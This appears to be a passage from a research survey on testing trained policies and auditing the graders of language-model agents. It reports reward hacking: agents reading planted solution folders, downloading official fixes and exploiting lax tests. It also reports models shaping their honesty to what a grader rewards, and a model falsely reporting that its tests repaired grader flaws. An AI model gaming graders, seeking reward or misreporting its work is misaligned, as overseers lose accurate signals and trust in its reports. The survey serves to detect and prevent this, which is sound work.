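An engineer can also test a policy after training by starting it in many different situations and looking for the ones where it does badly. Planning researchers call this action-policy testing. It is good at finding policies that have learned badly, but whether it can expose a bad objective depends on what the tester compares the policy with.

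### Failures that a better policy would avoid

Earlier testers looked for situations in which a policy ended in failure, such as a crash. But if a truck swerves into a car's lane too late for anyone to brake, the crash tells the tester nothing about the policy driving the car. In 2022, Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues, in *Debugging a Policy*, proposed a stricter definition. A state *s* is a bug in policy π only if some other policy would do better from it:

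|V(π, s) − V*(s)| > 0.

V(π, s) measures how well π does from *s*, and V*(s) is the best any policy could do from *s*. The tester chooses what V measures. Steinmetz and colleagues used the cost of the policy's plan, and also a simpler measure, whether the policy reaches the goal.

Unavoidable failures can be common. In *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022) tested a policy that lands a simulated spacecraft. They searched for alternatives from the states where it failed and found that at least half of the failures were unavoidable.

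To generate test states, Steinmetz and colleagues start with a pool that contains only the normal starting state. They repeatedly pick a state from the pool, take up to five random actions from it, and add the resulting state if it contains a fact or pair of facts that no state in the pool has. They stop when the pool has 200 states or time runs out. The random choice of actions favours those that lead to states where the policy needs a long plan. In Blocksworld, the policy failed to reach the goal, even though it was reachable, from 8.5% of test states without this preference and 64.4% with it.

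### Proving that a better plan exists

Finding the best plan from every test state would be too slow, so testers use bounds on the best plan's cost. The cost of any known plan is an upper bound, because the best plan can't cost more. A lower bound comes from a proof that no plan costs less than a certain amount.

If a policy delivers a parcel in 9 actions, a known plan with 7 shows that it could have done better, because the plan's length is an upper bound on the optimal cost. A lower bound of 4 doesn't show this, since the best plan might still take 9. Steinmetz and colleagues prove that lower bounds don't help confirm bugs even when the tester compares two states, because the upper bound alone would confirm any bug that such a comparison confirms. But if a lower bound equals the policy's own cost from a state, the policy is optimal from that state.

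The tester has to find a better plan, or at least prove that one exists. Steinmetz and colleagues did this with a program that improves existing plans and a search that looks two actions ahead, then lets the policy take over. They tested ASNets, neural networks that learn from small problems in a planning domain and then handle larger ones, only on problems that the policy could solve from the normal starting state.

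The results varied a lot. In Gripper, where a robot carries balls between rooms, the policy reached the goal from every test state, but the plan improver found a more efficient plan for 90% of those states. In Spanner, the tests found no bugs. Testing took hours for each problem, partly because these networks needed at least 0.2 seconds per decision.

### Metamorphic relations

A metamorphic relation is a known link between the answers to two related problems, which lets a tester find a mistake without knowing either answer. Eniser and colleagues used pairs of states in which one is easier than the other. In their highway game, removing a car ahead makes a state easier, because any driving decisions that avoided a crash before would still avoid one. If the policy gets through the heavier traffic but crashes in the lighter traffic, the crash was avoidable.

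Writing the relations by hand for three games took little expertise. In the highway game, where the right answers could also be computed, the method found 553 bugs on average, compared with 589 for a perfect test.

Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing*, derive such relations automatically from the planning model. Their program computes a number D(s, t) that satisfies

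D(s, t) ≤ h*(s) − h*(t),

where h* is the cost of the best plan from a state. Suppose D(s, t) = −2, so that reaching the goal from *t* costs at most 2 more than from *s*. If the policy needs 5 actions from *s*, the best plan from *t* takes at most 7. A policy that takes 9 actions from *t* therefore has a bug there. The program stores these upper bounds and passes them between states as testing goes on, so one good plan can expose mistakes in many places.

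Combined with search, this method flagged 5% to 84% of the states that all the methods had time to check, depending on the domain, and matched or beat every other method in eight of nine domains. Without the slower search tools, it found bugs sooner, and in three domains a search-based method needed more than half an hour to catch up.

In *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing*, Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann (2026) compare a policy with versions of itself saved during training. If a saved version does better from a state, that state is a bug. A saved version can help even if it never reaches the goal, because the test can switch between versions and use each for the part it does well. These comparisons were competitive with the best existing methods, and combining the two worked better still.

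Similar tests work on agents that navigate from camera images. *Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing* (Wu, Tang et al., 2025) tested four neural planners in simulated homes. One agent took 367 steps to find a toilet, but only 113 when it had an extra destination to visit on the way. On average, 31.9% of the tests exposed this kind of inefficiency. Some of these cases may reflect bad luck instead of poor decisions, since an agent that doesn't know where the toilet is can find it by chance during a detour.

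### The tests approve the wrong parcel robot

All these tests of efficiency take the written objective as correct. A test based on the original parcel reward, which has no penalty for the wet floor, gives the following verdicts:

| | Wet route | Dry route |
|---|---|---|
| Return | 7 | 5 |
| Best possible return | 7 | 7 |
| Gap | 0 | 2 |
| Test result | No bug | Bug |
| What the author wants | No | Yes |

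The test passes the robot that the author would reject and flags the one that the author wants. A better bug-finding method would only produce these wrong results more reliably.

Metamorphic tests have the same problem. Suppose a robot correctly takes the dry route when the corridor is wet and the short route when it is dry. The written reward does not depend on water, so the best return is 7 either way. The robot earns only 5 when the corridor is wet, so the test reports a bug. Wu and colleagues use a relation of this type, in which changes to irrelevant features of a scene, such as lighting, should not make the agent's route shorter. Whoever runs the test decides which features are irrelevant, and the person who wrote the parcel robot's reward might well consider the floor irrelevant.

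The mistake becomes more serious if the engineer trains on the reported bugs. *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs* (Eniser, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that tests a policy repeatedly during training and starts some of its practice runs from the bugs found. It starts more runs from bugs when the policy's rewards are steady and fewer when they fluctuate, so that the policy can still handle normal starts. Across six simple games, the method clearly reduced the number of bugs in two, helped slightly in two and had mixed results in the other two. That is a modest improvement when the reward is sound, but with the original parcel reward, the method would give the robot extra practice at crossing the wet floor.

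Choosing between finished policies carries the same risk. *On Picking Good Policies* (Eisenhut, Fišer et al., 2025) uses bug tests to choose among versions of a policy saved during training. In a transport domain, policies chosen this way had bugs in 21% of test states, compared with 30% for policies chosen by the number of practice problems they solved. Under the parcel reward, this procedure would discard any saved version that still took the dry route.

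### Testing against something other than the reward

The definition of a bug allows the tester to use an objective other than the training reward. Steinmetz and colleagues point out that it often makes sense to test for a "must-have". For example, a self-driving car's reward may cover both crashes and travel time, but a tester can choose to check only whether the car avoids crashes wherever possible.

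Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, developed this into a full procedure for tasks in which an action can have several outcomes. The tester supplies a condition that defines unsafe states, and the procedure has three stages:

1. It runs the policy and, where chance would decide the outcome, favours outcomes that look closer to danger.
2. When a run ends in an unsafe state, it checks which of the earlier states were bugs, meaning that another policy could have guaranteed safety from there.
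3. It looks for the fault, which is the decision that took the system from a state where safety was still guaranteed to one where it wasn't.

In the parcel robot example, the unsafe condition is being on the wet floor. The robot starts outside the door, enters the doorway and steps onto the floor. The start and the doorway are both bugs, because the robot could have avoided the wet floor from either. The fault is the step onto the floor, since the robot could still have turned back in the doorway. If the doorway were slippery enough for the robot to slide onto the floor, entering it would be the fault instead.

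Jain and colleagues tested small neural networks on puzzles, a truck-driving task and standard control problems. Their best search method found faults in 86% of the unsafe runs, nearly always just one in each. It checked most states in a fraction of a second, although a few took far longer. Testing for safety took much less computation than testing for the best plan, because the search only has to find some way to stay out of danger. Changing a single decision per run wasn't enough to guarantee safety for a considerable share of the bugs.

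A fault shows that the policy broke the property when it didn't have to, but not whether the reward was the cause. The engineer can find out by comparing the policy's return with the best return that any behaviour respecting the property could earn, much as in a search for violations before training. The table makes this comparison for two parcel robots that both cross the floor.

| Wet-floor penalty in the reward | Return of the robot's wet route | Best return that stays dry | What is wrong |
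|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 5 | The reward prefers the wet route |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | The robot hasn't learned what the reward prefers |

The comparison has to use the *best* safe behaviour. Jain and colleagues' search often proves that a state is safe by finding a loop that the system can repeat forever, regardless of the goal. For the parcel robot, staying put is safe but returns 0. The wet route returns 4 under the corrected reward, so an engineer who compared those two numbers would wrongly blame the reward.

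Testers also need a way to run the policy in unusual conditions. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source tool that lets testers change a simulator's settings and apply their own tests. In one of the paper's hypothetical examples, a spacecraft hits the ground too fast because its reward puts too much weight on landing quickly. That landing would pass a test that checked only for high reward but fail one that checked the speed at impact.

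### Asking people about the bugs

An independent property helps only if somebody thinks of it, and the parcel author doesn't think of the floor. A tester could also use the reported bugs to check the reward. For each one, they could show people the policy's behaviour next to the higher-scoring alternative, without the scores, and ask which is better. If people nearly always choose the alternative, the policy needs more training. If they often prefer the policy's behaviour, the reward ranks those behaviours in the wrong order.

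Suppose a half-trained parcel robot still takes the dry route. The test reports this as a bug and presents the wet route as an improvement. Even if the objective's author never suspected a problem with the door, they now see the robot crossing a wet floor, perhaps for the first time, and reject the improvement.

This wouldn't work with the fully trained robot, because it already takes the wet route and the test would find no error. The tester should therefore include versions saved early in training. Sievers and colleagues already compare such versions, so their comparisons could supply suitable pairs.

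Two details would affect the count. Some methods, such as the automatic metamorphic tests, can prove that a better plan exists without producing it, which leaves the reviewer with nothing to examine. Bugs also come in clusters, so a single error in the reward can look like fifty if the reviewer sees fifty neighbouring states that all lead to the same wet corridor. The reviewer should see only one of them.

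Nobody appears to have tried counting bugs in this way. The nearest evidence is a user study in Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues' *Beyond Value* (2022), where AI researchers examined the predictions and evaluations an agent made while planning its moves in a strategy game. They found previously unknown flaws in its reasoning. This suggests that people can learn from inspecting an agent closely, but the participants were experts and were not looking for errors in the reward.

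### Three causes of bad behaviour

A robot that crosses a wet floor against its author's wishes may have any of three things wrong with it:

- **A wrong objective.** The reward has no penalty for the floor, so crossing it is the best policy.
- **Poor learning of a right objective.** The reward has a penalty of 3, but training stopped too early, as with the Q-learning agent that dived into pits.
- **A learned goal that matches the objective only in training.** The reward has the penalty, but the robot trained only on dry floors and learned to take the shortest route.

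The robots need different repairs. More training makes the first robot cross the floor more reliably. A larger penalty does not help the third robot, because the penalty never applied during its training.

New test conditions can often expose the third cause. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known agent that seemed to have learned to collect a coin but had really learned to run to the right. Moving the coin shows which goal the agent learned. Similarly, a tester can put a puddle in front of the parcel robot. The robot then gets less reward than it could under its own reward function, so an ordinary bug test will catch the error if the test states include puddles.

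### Models that aim at the grader

Højmark and colleagues studied a learned goal that is harder to expose. A language model may learn to do whatever it believes its grader rewards, which they call reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, such a model behaves exactly like one trying to do what they want. Adding more training situations may not help, because a model that predicts the grader correctly will score well in those too.

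Their test changes what the model believes about the grader:

1. A language model writes thousands of documents, such as memos and news articles, that describe a world in which the grader prefers one way of writing code and users prefer another.
2. The researchers train one copy of the tested model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. Both copies do the same programming tasks, and the researchers count how often each style appears.

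Let R(G: f, U: not f) be the rate of style *f* when the model believes that the grader wants it and users don't. The basic measure is

R(G: f, U: not f) − R(G: not f, U: f).

If a model uses the style 80% of the time in the first case and 30% in the second, the difference is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that follows users would have a negative difference. The researchers mostly report the difference on a logarithmic scale, so that rates near 0% or 100% don't hide an effect.

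In earlier trials, the documents described only one party's preference. A model told only that the grader likes a style may infer that users like it too, and adopt it for their sake. The researchers solved this problem by giving users the opposite preference to the grader's. They also avoided stating the preference in the prompt, because a capable model might recognise the test and answer accordingly.

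They first checked the method on three models they had deliberately trained to please a grader, users or OpenAI's leaders. The method identified the right target each time on short programming tasks. They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training.

One task forced the model to choose between keeping a promise of honesty and breaking it to finish the work:

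| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version broke its promise at about the same 87% rate before it read any documents, so the documents about finishing didn't make it less honest. Its behaviour changed when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. Its honesty depended heavily on what it thought would score well, much more than it had earlier in training.

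Across 14 sets of programming tasks, the preference for the grader over users and developers also tended to grow during training. Comparisons that didn't involve the grader changed little. In a separate experiment, training the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to hack its rewards increased the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

These results come from training versions of an older model, so they don't show how often released models behave this way. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the tasks they tested and can't rule out that an unnoticed difference between the documents favoured the grader. The experiments still give unusually direct evidence, because they change the model's belief and measure the effect instead of relying on what the model writes about its reasons.

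Other work they review suggests the same. Schoen et al. (2025) found that training a model to behave well carried over less to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders. Anthropic (2026) found that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguishes training tasks that are easier to hack from harder ones. Suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward.

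### Telling the causes apart

If only one cause is present, four tests can separate them:

| Test | Wrong objective | Poor learning | Wrong learned goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for higher-scoring behaviour in training conditions | Finds none | Finds some | Finds none |
| Search for higher-scoring behaviour in new conditions | Finds none | Finds some | Finds some where the goals conflict |
| Show the author the highest-scoring behaviour | Author objects | Author approves | Author approves |
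| Change the agent's beliefs about its grader | Behaviour need not change | Behaviour need not change | Behaviour changes if the goal is to please the grader |

The entries describe ideal tests. In practice, a search that finds nothing may have missed something, and an author may approve behaviour after seeing too little of it. For a language-model agent, nobody can compute the highest-scoring behaviour, so the engineer has to use the best of many attempts.

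These causes can also occur together. A reward-seeking model will exploit a flaw in its grader, and it will pass every test that uses the grader's score as the standard. Correcting the grader may stop that behaviour but leave the model just as likely to exploit the next flaw, which is a good reason to test graders before training starts.

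## How are the graders of language-model agents checked before training?

Graders take several forms. In a typical coding task, the agent receives a bug report and a copy of a software project, changes the code, and earns a reward of 1 if a set of tests then passes. For a maths problem, the grader may be a short program that extracts the final answer and compares it with the correct one. A second language model often judges open-ended work, such as a report or a web page, against a list of criteria.

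All of these can accept wrong work. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, writes A(c) = 1 if the grader accepts an output c, and T(c) = 1 if c really is correct. A false positive is an output for which

A(c) = 1 and T(c) = 0.

A wrong patch (a change to the code) that passes tests because they check too little is like an unintended plan, such as the one-action Blocksworld plan that is valid when the model lacks "clear".

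### Common flaws

*Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training language models to work in teams, includes a long list of grader flaws. The developers audited 147 environments (sets of tasks with their tools and graders) during training, and made 305 fixes across 114 code repositories. Leaving out crashes and similar technical failures, the main flaws were:

| Flaw | Repositories fixed |
|---|---|
| Feedback or error messages revealed the answer | 60 |
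| The grader was wrong, or nobody could pass the task | 34 |
| A constant or trivial answer earned much of the score | 16 |
| Work meant to be built from scratch relied on existing software | 15 |
| The agent could find an existing solution, or alter something the grader trusted | 14 |
| The reward favoured the wrong thing, such as using more tools | 11 |
| The work stored answers to known cases instead of computing them | 2 |

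A grader that rewards trivial answers has the same problem as a vacuous specification. In one environment, agents had to build a program that runs other programs. A version that reported an error for every input received 75% of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly that score.

Another grader tested programs that had to tell valid inputs from invalid ones. It multiplied the share of valid inputs accepted by the share of invalid inputs rejected. A program that accepts everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, as it should, but one that flips a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The developers fix such cases with Youden's J, which adds the two shares and subtracts 1. Accepting everything still scores 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, flipping a coin now scores 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0, and a perfect program still scores 1.

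The developers had also audited the environments before training, but they found many kinds of flaw only when the agents exploited them. Correcting one flaw often led agents to another. In one set of coding tasks, for example, the developers removed the official fixes from the project history, but agents downloaded them instead in 24 of 66 sessions. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the others.

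### Fuzzing

Fuzzing means running a program on many awkward inputs to find ones it handles wrongly. Ray applied it to graders for maths answers, tool calls (structured requests to use another program) and small coding tasks. Each grader had two versions, one with deliberate bugs and one that was stricter. A program altered outputs in ways that made most of them wrong, and both versions graded the results. Any output that only the buggy version accepted was a candidate exploit.

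Ray then added the missing checks one at a time to see which mattered most:

| Grader | Wrong outputs accepted by the buggy version | Most useful fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Maths answers | 83% | Requiring a clearly marked final answer |
| Tool calls | 87% | Checking the values in the call, not just its format |
| Code | 56% | Ignoring printed text and adding hidden tests |

The strict versions accepted none of the wrong outputs. These percentages don't show how often real graders fail, because Ray chose both the bugs and the kinds of test case. The trial on existing open-source tools is better evidence of that. One maths checker accepted 10 of 60 wrong outputs, all of which mentioned the right value without presenting it as the final answer. Whether that is a bug depends on how strict the task is meant to be. A checker for tool calls accepted none of 80 wrong outputs, but only because it couldn't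 parse any of them, so the test doesn't measure how well it checks their content.

Fuzzing is a form of counterexample search that needs no formal model, because the fuzzer only has to run the grader. But a clean result covers only the outputs that the fuzzer generated. Fuzzing also needs a test oracle, which is a way to determine whether an output is correct. Ray obtained one easily by starting from tasks with known answers, which made it possible to determine which alterations made an output wrong.

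### Attacks on existing coding tasks

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) tested other people's graders. SWE-bench Verified is a set of coding tasks based on real bug reports, each with tests and an official fix. For 49 of these tasks, Rajan asked the language model Claude Sonnet 4 for patches that would pass the tests without solving the problem.

At least one of the patches passed on 14 tasks, so the first version of the paper reported a rate of 28.6%. But on three of these tasks, the only patches that passed were the official fix described differently. The current version runs each remaining patch and the official fix on 6 to 12 inputs and compares the results. This leaves 11 tasks, or 22.4%.

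| Attacker | Tasks that accept a patch unlike the official fix | Tasks where the difference shows on an input from the bug report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the official fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The last column is the safer measure because a patch can differ from the official fix and still be a good solution. The tasks came from only two software projects, so the rates may not hold for the whole benchmark.

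The result also depends heavily on the attacker. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt similarly found that small networks often failed to exploit flawed rewards. An exhaustive search would avoid this problem, but it would need a formal model of each software project.

Weak tests have already let wrong code into training data. Rajan examined 873 agent runs from a public set that its creators had used to train a coding model. The creators had kept each run because its patch passed the tests. In 19.4% of the runs, the patch behaved differently from the official fix on a case that the bug report described. A language model reviewed these patches and judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes. With a second model's review, the figure was 6.4% if both models had to agree and 10.5% if one was enough, though no person checked either model's verdicts.

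Rajan tested graders of scientific work by corrupting correct outputs, for example by rescaling or shuffling them, and checking whether the graders rejected the results. Five of the 40 graders accepted clearly wrong outputs. Rajan's direct attacks had found none of these five flaws, because an attacker looks for a shortcut, while corruption also exposes loose tolerances and numbers that the grader never reads. Huang and colleagues used the same idea to find weak formal specifications.

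### Repairing a grader

The natural repair is to add a test that the wrong patch fails and the official fix passes. The wrong patch corresponds to a negative plan in hitting-set repair, and the official fix to a positive one.

Rajan had a language model write tests to block wrong patches, but 65 of the 105 tests with a clear result failed on the official fix. Those 65 resemble the "already holding" precondition in Blocksworld, which blocks the good plan as well as the bad one. A language model's claims about whether a test worked were also unreliable. Running the tests showed that 30 of 61 checkable claims that a test blocked a wrong patch were false. In one run, the model reported that 7 of 8 tasks were repaired, but execution confirmed only one. When Rajan later required each test to pass on the official fix and fail on the wrong patch, the process produced working tests for 290 of the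 324 wrong patches in the training data.

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, automate the whole cycle of attack and repair:

1. Move the grader to a separate sandbox, and copy over only the files that the agent was supposed to produce.
2. Let a "hacker" model read the grader's code and try to earn the reward without doing the task.
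3. Let a "fixer" model change the grader, the agent's environment or the list of files that the grader receives.
4. Keep the change only if a reviewer approves it, known honest solutions still pass, and a model starting afresh can still solve the task.
5. Attack the new version, and continue for up to 15 rounds.

They used a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna, for the repairs and tested the results against stronger models. The table shows how often Claude Opus 5's attempts succeeded on 102 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work.

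| Type of attempt | Original grader | After step 1 | After all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |
| Attack without help | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attack with hints about published exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attack with the grader's code visible | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

The last row best indicates how many flaws remain, because it depends least on the attacker's luck. By that measure, most of the hardened graders are still exploitable, although an agent that can't read them will find the flaws much less often. The rate was still falling when the process stopped, from 67.0% after 10 rounds to 63.1% after 15.

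Searching for attacks again after each repair worked better than repairing only once. When Zeng and colleagues collected up to 15 attacks before making a single repair, the rate with visible code was 72.5% without the checks in step 4 and 83.3% with them.

Those checks guard against graders that are too strict. Without them, the full process reduced attacks with visible code to 57.5%, but only 71.2% of honest attempts passed. Stored examples of good solutions are not enough to catch this problem. In one task, a repair passed all 11 stored solutions but would have rejected a new, correct one, and the error was found only because a model solved the task afresh. Hitting-set repair with the same 11 positive examples would also have missed the error.

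Xiaomi, which trains large models, describes a similar routine in its report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). A "hack agent" probed the prepared environments for shortcuts and the developers fixed what it found, repeating this until it found nothing more in any environment. They still audited the agents throughout training, because an improving agent may find shortcuts that the hack agent missed.

### Smallest repairs and proofs

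None of these loops searches for the smallest repair. Hitting-set diagnosis could find it for Ray's graders, although Ray didn't try this method. Each wrong output that the grader accepts would give a conflict, which is the set of checks that would reject that output. In the maths tests, checking for contradictory answers removed no false positives once the grader required a marked answer, so the smallest repair would probably leave that check out. It would probably also leave out the time limit for code, since the hidden tests had already removed every false positive. That could be a mistake, because without a time limit the grader may hang on a program that never stops.

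Diagnosis also needs a list of possible repairs, while a fixer model can rewrite anything. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, attacks with visible code succeeded 63.1% of the time when the fixer could change which files reached the grader, and 86.6% of the time when it could not.

The work closest to a planning-style proof deals with graders that contradict their task. Biyani and Dvijotham (2026), in *SpecGuard*, have one language model turn the task description into a formal specification without seeing the tests, and have another turn the tests into formal constraints. The proof checker Lean then tries to confirm that no program *f* can satisfy both:

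¬∃f. Spec(f) ∧ Test(f).

They tried this on coding tasks whose tests they had altered to contradict the description, as in ImpossibleBench. GPT-5.6 Sol proved the most conflicts, producing certificates for 51.1% of them. When conflicts shown by running the specification were also counted, Claude Fable 5 had the highest detection rate, at 72.8%. With Sol, the method wrongly declared 8.1% of the altered tasks free of conflict, compared with 39.8% when Sol simply judged the tasks. But the method raised more false alarms on unaltered tasks, 6.0% compared with 2.3%.

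Lean checks the logic of a certificate, but not whether the certificate represents the task and tests faithfully. In a manual audit, 52 of 60 certificates did so. Outside the benchmark, the method reported conflicts in 9 of 22 naturally occurring cases and proved 8 of them.

An author worried about false positives would need a different proof, that every program which passes the tests also meets the specification:

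∀f. Test(f) ⇒ Spec(f).

Most test suites will pass some wrong programs, because they cover a limited number of inputs and a program can be right on those and wrong on others. It is more useful to check whether any short or simple wrong answer passes. Planning methods are well suited to this check if someone can list the possible answers.

Suppose a tool call names one of 3 tools and fills two fields with one of 10 values each. A program could grade all 3 × 10 × 10 = 300 possible calls and prove that no wrong call in that format passes. With 20 possible actions, a program could still grade the roughly 3.4 million sequences of up to 5 actions, but there are about 10 trillion sequences of up to 10. An agent at a command line can type any text, so its possible actions can't all be listed, and using another model to search for wrong outputs that the grader passes is more practical.

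### What false positives do to training

A grader can be flawed without doing much damage. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained two copies of a small coding model on the same 250 tasks. One copy was rewarded using the original tests, with about 3 tests per task, and the other using a larger set, with about 105 per task. Zhang repeated this five times, with 400 training steps each time.

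The original tests inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points. But on new tasks, the model trained on the larger set of tests did only 0.20 points better than the one trained on the original tests, with a statistical upper bound of 0.75 points on the difference. Nearly half of the false positives were real bugs, and the rest were mostly disputes about what the larger set should require. The model made the same mistakes before training, and training didn't make them more common.

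Zhang also checked whether a small audit before training could predict where false positives would occur. The audit took 16 sample solutions per task and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. These counts had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the false positives rewarded in training. A developer with limited time could use such an audit to decide which tests to improve first.

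During training, a model can come to exploit other flaws in much of its output. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied coding tasks in which a model could supply its own tests or memorise the visible examples. They defined the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled outputs exploit the flaw. The onset varied widely between training set-ups, and models that exploited the flaw more often at the start didn't always reach the onset sooner.

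Their simulator predicts the onset without running the training. For each task, it stores the probabilities *S* that an output is correct, exploits the flaw or does neither. At each step it draws a batch of outputs *B* and updates the probabilities. In simplified form,

S(next) ∝ α(B) · S + β(B).

Here α strengthens or weakens existing tendencies, and β adds new ones. Both effects can carry over between tasks, so an agent that succeeds with a trick on one task can become more likely to try it on others. Deng and colleagues estimate these effects from real training runs.

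Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then predicted the onset of hacking in a 4-billion-parameter model in eight set-ups. The average error in the median onset was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of the larger model. One set-up had no error under either method, probably because hacking never reached half of the outputs before training ended. Without that set-up, the simulator's average error is 12.9%. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the real order of the set-ups. Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to choose four orderings of the training tasks, and hacking set in 96.6% later on average than with four standard orderings.

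SimHack works only on a flaw that is already known, and it needs earlier training runs on the same tasks and a program that detects when the flaw is used. The evidence for it covers two flaws and small models. But it estimates how soon training will produce the bad behaviour, which a counterexample search leaves open. The tolerance ε in a search near the best return is a much cruder guide to this.

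The two studies seem to reach different conclusions about how much a flawed grader matters, probably largely because their graders had different kinds of flaws. Zhang's false positives were wrong programs that differed from task to task, so learning one didn't help with the next. The flaws in SimHack let a single trick work on many tasks. If so, developers should give priority to flaws that many tasks share. Test scores also don't capture all the harm. *Avalon-M1* cites MacDiarmid et al. (2025), who found that models that learned to exploit coding graders also went on to engage in sabotage and other misaligned behaviour.

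### Stress tests for judges

When a language model does the grading, there may be no official fix to compare with. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, instead check what the score depends on. Their Evaluator Stress Test makes some variants of an answer that change only the format, such as turning paragraphs into bullet points, and others that change only the content. If Δ_fmt and Δ_cnt are the average drops in score from the two kinds of change, the test computes

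G = Δ_fmt / (Δ_fmt + Δ_cnt + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A high G means that the score owes more to format than to content.

In one example, a good summary has drops of 0.08 and 0.15, so G is about 0.35. A repetitive answer full of headings has drops of 0.31 and −0.12, because its score rose when the content changed. Its G is about 1.6, outside the paper's stated range of 0 to 1. The formula therefore needs a rule for negative drops. Without one, a content drop of −0.4 would make G negative, and the test would miss an obvious case.

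For agents in simulated worlds, the variants change details such as the physics settings, because a reward that vanishes after a slight change probably came from a bug in the simulator. Across 15 reinforcement-learning environments and 2,156 episodes labelled by experts, 78.4% of the test's warnings were correct (its precision), and it caught 81.7% of the real cases (its recall).

For language models, the paper reports an overall precision of 74.2% and recall of 78.6%. These can't be averages, because they equal the results for the best of its eight combinations of task and judge. The other seven had precision of 70.1% to 73.1% and recall of 73.7% to 76.8%.

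The metamorphic test is the planning counterpart of Akter and colleagues' test, and both depend on someone correctly deciding which changes shouldn't matter. They ran their test during training, where it gave a warning a median of three checkpoints before people noticed a decline in quality. A developer could also run it on existing answers before training, to check whether a judge scores answers too highly for using bullet points, but Akter and colleagues didn't test this.

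### Planted flaws

Lin and colleagues added errors to correct planning models to measure how many their tool could find. Two benchmarks measure how often agents exploit flaws deliberately placed in their environments.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) adds flaws to text-based games. The flaws are a hidden file containing the solution, a bug in the game's code, a file revealing the opponent's instructions, and a file that lets the agent change what the opponent sees. Each flaw comes with a function *h*(obs, a), which equals 1 if taking action *a* after observation *obs* exploits the flaw and 0 otherwise, so a program can count the exploits exactly without a judge.

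Exploitation rates for 12 models averaged 17.2%, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. In further tests with five models, exploitation generally rose as the games got harder. Forbidding exploitation reduced it but didn't eliminate it.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) placed the solution and the tests in a labelled folder in each of 89 command-line tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol accessed them in 34.5% of tasks when given no warning, 15.9% when given a general warning against unintended solutions, and none when told not to open solution or test files. Gemini 3.1 Pro accessed them in 47.7% of tasks when given no warning, 59.8% when given the general warning, and 16.3% when told not to read that folder.

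The rates without a warning may overstate deliberate cheating. The paper says a notice in the folder tells agents not to explore it, but the notice's printed text only describes the folder's contents. On the other hand, the benchmark misses any exploits of flaws that weren't planted.

How often a model exploits one kind of flaw also does little to predict how often it exploits another. Four of the models exploited 78–100% of the tasks they tried in ImpossibleBench. Of these four, GLM-5.2 exploited the planted files most often and the ImpossibleBench tasks least often.

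Researchers could also compare checking methods by inserting known errors into good graders and counting how many each method finds. Ray's work with buggy graders comes close to this, but it uses only one method and test cases designed for those bugs. None of these studies runs a planning tool on the same graders, so they provide no direct evidence of which approach finds more errors. Tool-call graders would be a sensible place to start, because their outputs are structured enough for an exhaustive search and Ray's fuzzer already handles them.

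## Where would a usable model of the agent's task come from?

Most of the planning tools start from a file that lists facts and actions. A learned agent usually comes with a simulator, a sandbox or a real building instead, and a planner can't read any of these. Somebody has to produce the file, and any mistakes in it limit what the tools can find.

### Writing the model by hand

Bercher and colleagues describe writing planning models as tedious and error-prone, even for experts. Modelling part of Remote Agent took weeks, and even the standard Rover benchmark contained a mistake. Online editors offer syntax highlighting and auto-completion but little help with improving an existing model.

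If the parcel author writes the model, it will also contain a locked door. Somebody else could write it, or a program could extract part of it from the simulator. For *Optimistic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Using Symbolic Model Estimates*, Sreedharan and Katz (2023) generated PDDL problem files for a set of grid puzzles directly from the simulator's code. Such a file lists the objects and the starting state, so it would record the parcel robot's door as open if the simulator does.

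### Learning the model from recordings

A program can also learn a model from traces, which are recordings of the actions an agent took and sometimes the states it passed through. The simplest method compares the states before and after each action. Facts that were true beforehand every time the action worked become its candidate preconditions, and facts that changed become its effects.

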